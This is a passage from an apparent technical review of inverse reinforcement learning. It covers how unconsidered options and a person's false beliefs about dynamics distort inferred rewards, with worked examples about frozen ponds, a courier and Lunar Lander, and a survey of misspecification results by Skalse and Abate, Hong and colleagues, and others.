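Psychological evidence suggests that attention is often related to preference, and many of these methods would work better if it were not. In experiments published in 2021, Morris, Phillips, Huang and Cushman found that people thought of options that had served them well in the past, even when that success was irrelevant to the current task. The participants then compared those few options by what the task required. So if a cook never thinks of tinned tomatoes, that is weak evidence that the cook generally dislikes them, even if they would have suited tonight's dish.

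*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) proposes that people also simplify the situation itself, planning with a version of the task that includes only some of its causes and effects. Its preregistered predictions explained which parts of a task people attended to in several planning experiments. A driver who plans around the two cars on the road and ignores everything parked beside it, for example, has not considered and rejected each route that depends on the parked cars.

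### From products to trajectories

Demonstrations make the problem much larger. In the earlier example, the robot steered for ten steps has about a million possible trajectories, and the number of sets of trajectories the person might have considered has more than 300,000 digits. Nobody can estimate a probability for each set, so the learner must describe the sets with a simple rule, such as "any path that avoids these squares".

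Constraint inference uses a person's choices to infer which options they considered. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from a known description of the task and looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. In the earlier rug example, a person who only wants to save time goes around the rug with probability 0.12 if both routes are open. If the rug is off limits, that probability rises to 1. After five walks around the rug, the data are about 42,000 times more likely with the constraint than without it.

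That works because the learner knows the reward. If it doesn't, a desire to keep the rug clean explains the same walks almost as well. With that desire and no constraint, each walk has probability 0.88, so all five walks are only 1.9 times more likely under the explanation with the constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so methods for inferring constraints generally assume the reward is observable.

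*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which even knowing the constraint is not enough to recover the reward. A person has two actions and may take the second at most three quarters of the time, which is exactly how often they take it. With β = 1 and no constraint, this behaviour would mean that the second action's reward was ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than the first's. With the constraint, the difference could be 1.10 or more, because a higher reward could not make the person take the second action more often.

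Some methods treat both the reward and the constraints as unknown. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several, including one that infers separate rewards and constraints for different segments of a demonstration. It calls the problem "relatively unexplored" and says that inferring both greatly increases the ambiguity. These methods model what a person is forbidden or unable to do, rather than options they failed to consider.

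Models of planning come closer to the latter. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) assumes that people search for a plan with limited effort, act on part of it and then plan again. The learner infers the person's goal together with their partial plans, so it does not have to assume that they found the best route. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the research into simplified planning to infer which parts of a task people tend to neglect. Its tests included a driving simulator.

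None of these methods estimates a general distribution over sets of trajectories along with the reward, as Aguiar and Kashaev did for sets of cereals. Collecting more demonstrations would not be enough, because a lasting limit on what someone can do looks the same as a lasting preference. Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee user spills most of the cup every time, which could mean that the user can't avoid spilling or prefers to spill.

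Whether a learner needs to distinguish options a person overlooked from options they value little depends on what the learner is for. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* proves that if consideration sets stay fixed, a researcher can calculate, without knowing those sets, how much money would compensate people for a price change. Any such population behaves exactly like one that considers everything but gives the overlooked options very low value, so the distinction isn't needed to predict what people will do or what a price rise will cost them. A robot acting on someone's behalf does need it, because the robot can choose an option the person overlooked and has to know what that option is worth to them.

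The economists' methods suggest what extra data to collect. Letting the coffee user guide the robot arm by hand instead of with a joystick changes what they can do but should not change what they want. If the coffee then stays in the cup, the joystick caused the earlier spills. The robot could also ask the user to keep the cup as level as possible, which serves the same purpose as a large subsidy. This fixes the goal, so the user's best attempt shows the limits of their choice set.

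## What goes wrong when the person is mistaken about how the world works?

A person can know all their options and still be wrong about what those options lead to. Suppose a walker can cross a frozen pond or take a detour. The detour has a reward of −3, and falling on the ice has a reward of −100. The real chance of slipping is 0.3, but the walker believes it is 0.01. They expect crossing to give a reward of 0.01 × (−100) = −1, which is better than −3, so they cross.

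The learner knows the real chance of a fall and assumes that the walker does too. Let F be the penalty for a fall. If the walker always picks what they expect to be best, crossing implies that 0.3F < 3, so the learner concludes that F is less than 10. A robot with that reward will also cross, because it expects a smaller penalty from crossing than the detour's 3. By the walker's own values, the average penalty for crossing is 30, so the robot does 27 worse than if it had taken the detour.

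A learner that used the walker's belief would conclude from 0.01F < 3 only that the penalty for a fall is less than 300. This conclusion is weaker than the first learner's, but it doesn't wrongly exclude the true value.

One reason to learn a reward instead of copying actions is that the robot can do better than the person, but here it repeats the walker's mistake even though it knows how slippery the ice is. It will also be careless in places where the walker judges the danger correctly. If a wet staircase has a 0.2 chance of a fall and the walker knows it, they would give up as much as 20 units of reward to avoid the stairs, but the robot would give up less than 2.

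### Where beliefs enter the calculation

The *soft Bellman equation* extends Boltzmann-rational choice to tasks with many steps. Economists and IRL researchers arrived at it separately, as Rawat and Rust describe. With believed dynamics, it reads

Q(s, a) = Σ **p̂(s′ | s, a)** [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

and the person takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

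The first sum runs over next states and the other two over actions. The symbols mean the following:

- s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state.
- r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step.
- γ is the discount factor.
- Q(s, a) is the total reward the person expects if they take action a now and keep choosing in the same way.
- V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing. It is a "soft" maximum, slightly above the best Q, and it approaches the best Q as β grows.
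- **p̂(s′ | s, a)** is the probability that the person gives to each next state. These are the believed dynamics. Standard IRL uses the real dynamics, p, here.

In the ice example, let γ = 1 and suppose the task ends once the walker has crossed, fallen or finished the detour, so that V is 0 afterwards. The walker's beliefs give Q(cross) = −1 and Q(detour) = −3, so at β = 1 they cross with probability 0.88. With the real dynamics, Q(cross) would be −30 and the walker would almost never cross. But a learner that assumes the real dynamics and doesn't know F can still fit the walker's choices by lowering its estimate of F until 0.3F = 1.

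| Slip chance the learner assumes | Cost of a fall that explains crossing 88% of the time | What the robot expects crossing to cost | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (believed) | 100 | 30 | Takes the detour |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6 | Takes the detour |
| 0.3 (real) | 3.33 | 1 | Crosses |

All three rows predict the same choices by the walker, so watching more crossings cannot show which is right. A learner that uses the real chance will become certain that a fall is barely worse than a detour. The middle row understates how bad a fall is by a factor of five, but the error is harmless here because the robot takes the detour whenever F is above 10.

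A good fit doesn't show that the learner's assumptions are right in larger tasks either. Whatever dynamics the learner assumes, the reward r̂(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly. Suppose V is 0 in every state. Then Q equals r̂ whatever the transition probabilities are, and V(s) = (1/β) log Σ P(a | s) = (1/β) log 1 = 0, as supposed. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator and point out that it generally differs from the true reward. Behaviour can therefore be evidence against the assumed dynamics only if the learner restricts the form of the reward, for example by requiring the same penalty for every fall.

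Beliefs also affect the values of earlier states, because the person computes V(s′) with the same p̂. Suppose the walker could have taken a bus, with a reward of −2, instead of walking to the pond. Under their own beliefs, being at the edge of the pond is worth −0.87, so they usually skip the bus. Under the real dynamics, it is worth −3. A learner that assumes the walker uses the real dynamics, is given the reward for a fall, and observes only how often the walker skips the bus will infer that the bus ride has a reward of −4.1 rather than −2.

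Some IRL methods learn directly from recorded transitions, without an explicit model of the dynamics. Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still implicitly assume that people's beliefs are correct. In this example, about 30% of the recorded crossings would include a fall, so such a method would use the real chance of falling even though no one had entered it.

### Missing options and mistaken consequences

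In a deterministic world, where each action has one possible result, a false belief can have the same effect as a missing option. Someone who wrongly thinks the garden door is locked will not consider any path through it, so those paths are missing from their choice set. A learner that includes them makes a choice-set error. The error belongs to class A2 if the person's best path does not go through the door, and to B2 if it does.

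If the options are plans such as "try the door", the same belief can also count as an error about consequences, as in the rug example, because it changes which trajectory the plan stands for. Either description works, although the probabilities may differ a little, because two plans that lead to the same trajectory add two terms to the Boltzmann denominator, while the trajectory adds only one.

Someone who thinks a locked door is open may walk up to it, find it locked and turn back. They chose to go through the door, rather than picking that walk from a list of possible trajectories. A learner that treats the walk as their choice has to infer a reward function that makes visiting a locked door worthwhile.

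In an uncertain world, a mistaken belief can leave the options the same but change their expected consequences. The walker and the learner agree that the walker can cross or take the detour, and that crossing may end in a fall. They disagree about the grounding function ψ, which maps each option to what it stands for. The learner's ψ maps "cross" to a safe crossing with probability 0.7 and a fall with probability 0.3, while the walker's ψ gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

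Treating the trajectories as options would be a further mistake, because nobody can choose to cross without falling. A learner that did so would attribute lucky outcomes to the person's preferences. Rawat and Rust note that an influential IRL method from 2008 made this mistake by spreading probability over whole trajectories, which produced a bias towards risk-seeking when outcomes were random. A 2010 version removed the bias by separating the randomness in people's choices from the randomness in the world.

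Freedman and colleagues used deterministic gridworlds in which each option was a single path, so their averages for the five classes do not measure errors like the walker's. The test for a reversal is still whether the person's choice is better than the average option. If the learner uses the walker's beliefs, crossing is worth −1 and the average option −2, so its estimate moves in the right direction. If it uses the real chances, crossing is worth −30 and the average option −16.5, so its estimate moves in the wrong direction.

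The reversal can be extreme. Suppose a Bayesian learner with β = 1 starts by treating the true reward and its exact opposite, under which falls and detours are both pleasant, as equally likely. After seeing one crossing, it gives the true reward a probability of 88% if it uses the walker's beliefs about the chance of falling, and about two in a trillion if it uses the real chance.

### Why comparing finished trajectories avoids the problem

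A finished trajectory records what happened, so the person can judge it without predicting anything. Its reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and that sum doesn't include any transition probabilities.

Suppose the learner already has the correct penalty for a detour, 3, and shows the walker two records, one of twenty detours and one of a single fall. The walker prefers the twenty detours, which have a total penalty of 60, so the penalty for a fall must be above 60, whatever the walker believes about the chance of slipping. A robot that combines this answer with the real slip chance of 0.3 calculates an expected penalty above 18 for crossing, so it takes the detour. The answer would also reveal the earlier mistake, because a learner that had settled on a penalty of 3.33 for a fall would have predicted the opposite preference.

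The learner can narrow the range by asking more questions. The walker would rather take 33 detours than fall once, but would rather fall once than take 34, which puts the penalty for a fall between 99 and 102. The walker's answers become unreliable when the two options are almost equally bad, so the learner would have to ask those questions several times.

The learner cannot tell from these answers what the walker believes about ice, so it still cannot predict whether they will cross tomorrow or recognize that they need a warning. The answers also don't show the real chance of slipping. A robot that knew exactly how bad a fall would be but used the walker's estimate of 0.01 would cross.

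The two records also don't show how the walker feels about risk, because neither involves an uncertain outcome. A cautious person might accept a sure loss of 50 to avoid a 0.3 chance of losing 100, although the average loss from taking the chance is 30. The calculation also assumes that twenty detours are twenty times as bad as one, which may be wrong for somebody who minds each detour more than the last.

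The record also has to be complete. If it leaves out some of what happened, the learner must fill the gaps with its own model of the dynamics. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) shows how errors in that model carry over into the learned reward.

### Evidence that people hold such beliefs

People's mistakes about dynamics are often systematic, so collecting more behaviour does not average them out. According to Reddy and colleagues, a 1981 study of intuitive physics by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green found that people's judgements about projectiles were closer to the old theory of impetus than to Newton's laws. In impetus theory, a moving object carries a force that keeps it going.

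Reddy and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018, when 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players acted as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. They were not very aware of their mistake about gravity. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement was 1.17 with "I didn't crash" but 4.58 with "I intuitively understood the physics of the game".

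Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded ten people playing a version of the same game. These players also did not account properly for gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways.

Both groups were small, and false beliefs may not be the only cause of the crashes. The 2018 study estimated the physics that would make the players' actions sensible, and the estimated game was slower than the real one. Slow reactions could produce the same estimate. People may also know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. The effect on a learner is similar, because the learner needs the dynamics that the person planned with.

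Experience does not always remove such errors. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of where professional tennis players aim their serves, which attributes the players' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs about their chances of winning. The researchers could estimate those beliefs because they took the reward as known, assuming that a server wants to win the game. Rawat and Rust also cite laboratory experiments from 2025 in which people's beliefs departed from Bayes' rule, but say there is still little work on whether suboptimal behaviour comes from irrational beliefs or from an inability to optimise.

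People also tend to overestimate their control over chance events, a bias that the psychologist Suzanne Thompson reviewed in 1999 under the name *illusion of control*. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled it by raising each real probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

p̂(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s, a)ⁿ

The person's beliefs are correct when n = 1. As n grows, the person becomes more certain that the most likely outcome will happen. The walker's belief corresponds to n ≈ 5.4, which turns odds of 7 to 3 against slipping into about 99 to 1.

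Chan and colleagues model *optimism* differently, by multiplying each probability by exp(ω × the value of the outcome), where a larger ω means more optimism. With ω ≈ 0.0375, this formula also turns a slip chance of 0.3 into 0.01. But if the ice gets worse and the real chance rises to 0.7, the walker with an illusion of control is 99% sure of falling, while the optimist puts the chance at about 5%. A learner that had seen both walkers only before the ice got worse could not tell them apart.

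Optimism also makes inference harder because the person's beliefs depend on their reward function. If a fall reduced the optimist's reward by 10 instead of 100, they would put the chance of slipping on the first pond at 0.23 and expect crossing to reduce their reward by 2.3 instead of 1. Their willingness to cross is therefore poor evidence that they don't mind falling.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with several biases, including these two, and measured how much probability the learner ended up giving to the true reward. A learner that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. But a learner with the right model of the bias could sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. For example, in a grid of slippery ice, a rational person beside a hole moved away from it whichever of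 two rewards was larger. An optimist took the risk and headed for the larger reward, so the learner could tell which one they preferred.

False beliefs can also make a person seem to want something more than they do. In one gridworld used by Hong and colleagues, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint or continue past lava to a goal. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The person underestimated this risk, so they often continued when stopping would have been wiser. A learner that assumes the person knew the risk has to explain this behavior by overestimating the goal's reward. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the person's beliefs.

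*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models mistakes about facts, such as which restaurants are open. These mistakes work in the same way, because they change where the person expects a route to lead. In one example, somebody takes a long route towards a noodle shop that is closed and ends up eating at a vegetarian cafe. The route is evidence that they wanted noodles only if they thought the noodle shop was open. In another, somebody goes to a donut shop although a second branch is closer. They may prefer the shop they chose, or may not know that the closer one is open.

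The researchers also asked 71 people to explain such routes in their own words. People mentioned both false beliefs, and the three explanations they gave most often for each route were the three that the model ranked highest. This is evidence about how people interpret each other, not about how often they are mistaken about restaurants. But a learner that assumes everyone knows the facts cannot consider one participant's explanation for the trip to the donut shop, "He did not know there was a closer location".

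## How large can the reward error be when the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong?

In the ice example, the walker put the chance of slipping at 1% when it was 30%. Many mistakes will be smaller than that. A slightly wrong assumption about someone's beliefs can lead to only a slightly wrong reward if the learner has just a few numbers to estimate. But if the learner allows for every possible reward function, even a tiny error can reverse its conclusion about the reward.

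Suppose a courier can cross a pond or take a detour worth 0. A safe crossing is worth 100 and a fall is worth −890. The courier thinks the chance of a fall is 10%, so they expect crossing to be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 890 = 1, and they usually cross. The real chance is 11%, which makes crossing worth 0.89 × 100 − 0.11 × 890 = −8.9. A learner that assumes the courier knows the real chance infers that crossing is worth 1, and a robot that acts on this estimate crosses too.

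When the stakes are higher, an even smaller error can have the same effect. Suppose the courier believes the chance of a fall is 10%, but it is actually 10.1%. If a safe crossing is worth 1,000 and a fall is worth −8,990, the expected value of crossing is again 1 under the courier's belief, but about −9 under the true probability.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares reward functions by how they rank *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. Comparing their numerical values would be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the ranking, while a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, which reverses the ranking.

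Their measure, a *STARC* distance, takes three steps:

1. Strip from each reward function everything that has no effect on how it ranks policies, given the dynamics and the discount factor.
2. Scale what is left to a length of 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. The courier's true reward and the inferred one are at distance 1, because there is only one decision and they rank its options in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the error is at most 0.5 is of little use. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

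### Reward changes that leave behaviour the same

Skalse and Abate's results depend on two ways of changing a reward function without changing what the person does. The first is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a commuter can walk straight to the office or stop at a café on the way. Let Φ be 1,000 for the café and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.90. Entering the café then adds 900 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000, which is 900 after discounting. The changes cancel, so the commuter has no reason to behave differently.

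They don't cancel for a commuter with γ = 0.91, who discounts the later penalty to 910 and so loses 10 by stopping. A learner that assumes 0.90 predicts the same behaviour from both reward functions, so it cannot tell them apart. But if the stop was originally worth between 0 and 10, the commuter with γ = 0.91 would stop at the café under the original reward function and not under the other. Increasing Φ widens that range without limit.

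The second change, which Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The dynamics matter because they set the probabilities used in that average. All three reward functions below make the courier equally likely to cross if the courier believes the chance of a fall is 10%.

| Worth of a safe crossing | Worth of a fall | Average at 10% | Average at 11% |
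|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −890 | 1 | −8.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −98 | 892 | 1 | 10.9 |

Some learners consider only rewards that depend on the current state and action, not on the next state. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that redistribution alone then leaves the reward unchanged, but potential shaping also comes to depend on the dynamics, because the bonus γΦ(s′) must be averaged over the possible next states.

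Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example in which the reversal happens across a whole grid. On a slippery grid, someone who tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of those three rightward moves and −1 for each leftward one. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. Each action has the same average reward under both functions, so behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish them. On a grid that is not slippery, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

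### No guarantee, however small the error

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one only if the learner has exactly the right dynamics and discount factor. They added that if the assumed values were nearly right, the two rewards would presumably rank policies similarly.

A 2024 paper found that if the assumed dynamics differ at all from those the person plans with, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to lie within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true reward. The same is true of the discount factor, as long as the person's actions have some effect on what happens next. The result applies to any model in which the two kinds of change to the reward have no effect on behaviour, including perfect optimality, Boltzmann-rational choice and the model based on the soft Bellman equation. It holds whether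 the distance is measured using the person's dynamics, the learner's or some third set.

The figure of 0.5 follows from the examples above. For any two sets of dynamics, there are two reward functions that lead to identical behaviour under one set but are almost a distance of 1 apart under the other. A learner that sees this behaviour has to choose one reward function, and no choice can be closer than about 0.5 to both.

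Some errors are harmless. A wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies, because changing β only rescales the reward. Skalse and Abate also proved that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice still finds the best policies if the person chooses by some other rule, provided the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. That proof requires the learner to have the right dynamics and discount factor.

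Even if every assumption is right, a small error in the observed behaviour can also cause a large error in the inferred reward. Someone with very weak preferences acts almost at random, and so does someone with exactly the opposite preferences. A small sampling error is enough to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate proved that small observation errors can still cause large reward errors when very small rewards are ruled out.

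These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with almost all others. The proofs also assume that any reward function is possible. If the possible reward functions are limited to those that reward only one transition in the environment, the negative result about the discount factor no longer applies, because no two of them differ by potential shaping.

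### A bound that shrinks with the error

Hong and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in the learner's model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the person's real behaviour and what the learner would predict from the true reward. This is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its predicted probability, and it is 0 if the prediction is exact.

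A small error in the learner's model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward has one unknown parameter θ. If θ is near 0 they like low numbers, and if it is near 1 they like high ones. The learner sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But the person has a bias the learner doesn't know about: only if θ is below 0.001, they overvalue a minute interval around the number 1 by a factor of a billion. A learner that knew about the bias would conclude that θ is near 0. The interval can be so narrow that the person hardly ever picks a number in it, so the divergence between the person's actual behavior and the learner's model of it can be as small as one likes.

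Hong and colleagues proved that such a person can exist for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. They consider the case unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the learner happened to see.

To exclude such cases, they assume that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The learner's error then has a limit:

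average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence

If the person and the learner differ only in the dynamics they use, there is also a limit on the divergence:

divergence ≤ 2|A|R_max / (1 − γ)² × error in the dynamics

|A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. The error in the dynamics is the sum of the differences in probability over the next states, for whichever state and action make that sum largest. Someone who moves five percentage points of probability from one result to another has an error of 0.1.

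With four actions, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 2 × 4 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 80, so the limit on the squared error in θ is 160/c. But the divergence in that setting cannot exceed about 21 whatever the two sets of dynamics are, because no action's predicted probability can be lower than about one in 1.5 billion. The formula is therefore informative only when the error is below about 0.026. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, where γ is 0.98, the formula multiplies the error by at least 75,000.

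The limit for a wrong discount factor is tighter. If the learner assumes 0.90 and the person uses 0.89, the divergence is at most about 7.3 with the same four actions and R_max = 1.

The log-concavity assumption can also fail in ordinary tasks. It requires that once increasing a parameter has made an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

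### The experiments

The formulas are loose, but Hong and colleagues measured reward errors that rose less than in proportion to the divergence. They used three 8-by-4 versions of the gridworld described earlier, in which a simulated person underestimates the risk of being pushed off course. The only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal, which the learner chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. The learner had access to the person's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling error. The researchers found the same pattern when they made the person's beliefs less accurate and when the person discounted the future too heavily.

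In Lunar Lander, the unknown number was the position of the landing pad. The researchers simulated players who misjudged how strongly the thrusters would push the craft, and players who were still learning the game. Again, when the divergence was small, the error was small too.

In another experiment, the demonstrator was a program trained to imitate the pooled play of ten people. The learner modeled the demonstrator as a mixture of near-optimal play and this imitation. The reward error fell as the imitation's share of the mixture increased, and there was no sign that a nearly correct model could produce a terrible reward estimate.

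This is encouraging, but a mixture of that kind moves directly towards the right answer, whereas a designer's successive models of people may improve in one respect and get worse in another. The learner also had only one number to estimate in each experiment, so it had few ways to go wrong.

### How both results can be true

In the courier's pond example, suppose the learner already knows that a safe crossing is worth 0 and has to find only the penalty for a fall, F. The courier believes the chance of falling is 10% and behaves as if crossing carries an expected penalty of 0.10F. The learner uses 11%, so it solves 0.11F̂ = 0.10F and gets F̂ ≈ 0.91F. An error of one percentage point makes the estimate 9% too low, which is unlikely to matter. The conclusion reversed earlier because the learner also had to estimate the value of a safe crossing, and large values for the two outcomes could almost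 cancel.

Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one best set of parameters, which rules out different reward functions that predict the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also criticise the log-concavity assumption, which Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined, and the use of plain numerical distance between parameters.

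The choice of distance accounts for part of the disagreement. If we divide all of the courier's rewards by 890, so that none is larger than 1, the courier expects crossing to be worth 0.001 when it is really worth −0.01. The STARC distance is still 1, because the robot still picks the worse of two options, but it loses only 0.01. With rewards of limited size and a single decision, a small error in beliefs can cause only a small absolute loss, as long as the robot acts under the dynamics that the learner assumed. Over many steps the losses can add up, which is why 1 − γ appears squared in the denominator of Hong and colleagues' formula.

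In practice, whether a designer can tolerate small errors in the assumed beliefs depends on how much is known about the reward in advance. If everything about a task is known except where the robot should land, small errors are probably tolerable. A large neural network that can assign any value to any transition is closer to the case that Skalse and Abate describe, though their theorems do not show how often a trained network would end up with one of the bad answers.

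### When the demonstrator's world really is different

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem, in which the demonstrator and the learner act in environments with different dynamics. For example, a self-driving car might learn from demonstrations given in another model of car. The learner tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did.

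They proved a limit on how much true reward this costs, compared with learning from demonstrations given in the learner's own environment:

loss ≤ γR_max / (1 − γ)² × difference in dynamics

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and a difference of 0.1, the limit is 9, while the total reward in such a task can range from −10 to 10.

In their worked example, a demonstrator always takes the good action, which leads to a state worth 1 per step 95% of the time and to a state worth −1 per step the rest of the time. In the learner's environment, the good action never fails. To match the demonstrator's record, the learner has to end up in the bad state 5% of the time, so it deliberately takes the bad action that often. The resulting loss is 0.9, a tenth of the limit, although both grow in proportion to the difference.

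Viano and colleagues address this by training the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent acts 5% of the time in this example, it accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can always take the good action and the loss disappears. In simulated grids, their method stayed close to the best possible performance as the mismatch grew, while the standard method got steadily worse. When there was little mismatch, their method did slightly worse than the standard one. The designer must choose how often the opponent acts, and the main comparisons use the setting that worked best.

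The demonstrators in this study understood their own environment. Someone with false beliefs plans with one set of dynamics, but the states they visit depend on the real dynamics, so the limit does not directly apply to them.

### The right kind of bias in the wrong amount

The 2021 simulations by Chan and colleagues also tested how accurate a model of a biased person needs to be. In 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate reward functions, wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did when the learner modelled them correctly. A simulated driving task gave the same result.

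In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the two rewards are similar in size.

In many cases, getting the kind of bias right was enough, even when its assumed strength was wrong. A learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor when the person planned only a few steps ahead, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. These results support the hopeful view, but all the people were simulated, and in the random environments each reward function had only three unknown numbers with four possible values each.

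### Choosing the safest answer among many

If several reward functions fit the data equally well, most methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proposes keeping the whole set and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over it. If that loss is still too high for the purpose, the data aren't good enough and the learner needs more feedback.

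This protects against ambiguity but not against false assumptions, because it works only if the true reward is in the set. The learner in the ice example wrongly concluded that the penalty for a fall was below 10. Crossing is the better choice for every penalty in that range, so the robust method would also select crossing, and would calculate a worst-case loss of 0 when the real loss was 27.

A designer could extend the method to include uncertainty about the walker's beliefs. If the learner allows that the walker may have believed the chance was anywhere between 1% and 30%, the penalty could be as high as 300. Crossing could then be up to 87 worse than the detour but at most 3 better, so the robot takes the detour.

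### Learning from several environments

Data from more than one environment can remove some of the ambiguity. The three reward functions in the courier's table match at a 10% chance of falling but not at 11%, so watching the courier on two ponds with different ice would tell them apart. Skalse and Abate credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with showing in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity. The teaching method in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also combines environments, but its simulated teacher knew the dynamics of every one.

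A real demonstrator may not notice that the dynamics have changed. Suppose a walker can take a detour worth 0 or cross a frozen pond, where a safe crossing is worth 2 and a fall −18. On Monday the chance of a fall is 5%, which the walker knows, and crossing is worth 1 on average. With β = 1, the walker crosses 73% of the time. By Friday the ice has thawed and the chance is 15%, so crossing is worth −1 on average. The learner knows both real chances and assumes that the walker does too. It infers the average value of crossing on each day from how often the walker crosses, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, the values of a safe crossing and a fall.

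| Chance of a fall the walker believes on Friday | How often they cross on Friday | Inferred worth of a safe crossing | Inferred worth of a fall | Chance of a fall at which a robot would stop crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (correct) | 27% | 2 | −18 | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.5 | −8.5 | 15% |
| 5% (no change noticed) | 73% | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 3% | 80% | 0.8 | 4.8 | Never |

If the walker misses the thaw entirely, the learner infers that the walker doesn't mind falling. In general, the inferred difference in reward between a safe crossing and a fall is the true difference multiplied by the change the walker believes happened and divided by the real change. If the walker notices only half of the thaw, the inferred difference is half the true one. If the walker thinks the ice has got thicker, its sign flips, and the learner infers that the walker prefers falling to crossing safely.

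With Monday's data alone, the learner would be uncertain about falls, because many pairs of values would fit. Adding Friday's data removes that uncertainty but leaves a wrong answer that fits both days perfectly. A method that seeks out environments with different dynamics could therefore make the inference worse, unless the demonstrator can see the differences or someone points them out.

A third pond could reveal the mistake. Suppose its ice is visibly cracked and the walker correctly puts the chance of a fall at 15%. The real chance was the same at Friday's pond, but the walker will cross this one 27% of the time and crossed Friday's 73% of the time. If each outcome has the same reward at both ponds, no reward function can explain the difference, so the learner would have to consider that the walker was wrong about the risk at one of them.

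## Can a learner infer what the person believes as well as what they want?

A learner that suspects someone is wrong about the world could try to infer their beliefs along with their reward function. Behaviour alone is not enough, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. For example, the walker's crossings of the frozen pond fit a believed 1% chance of a fall with a penalty of 100 as well as a believed 30% chance with a penalty of 3.33. The learner can work out either the belief or the penalty if it already knows the other.

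False beliefs can also make it hard to tell which of two opposite things a person wants. Someone who always pushes a joystick to the left may want the robot arm to go left, or may want it to go right and think the controls are reversed.

### Why simple explanations are not enough

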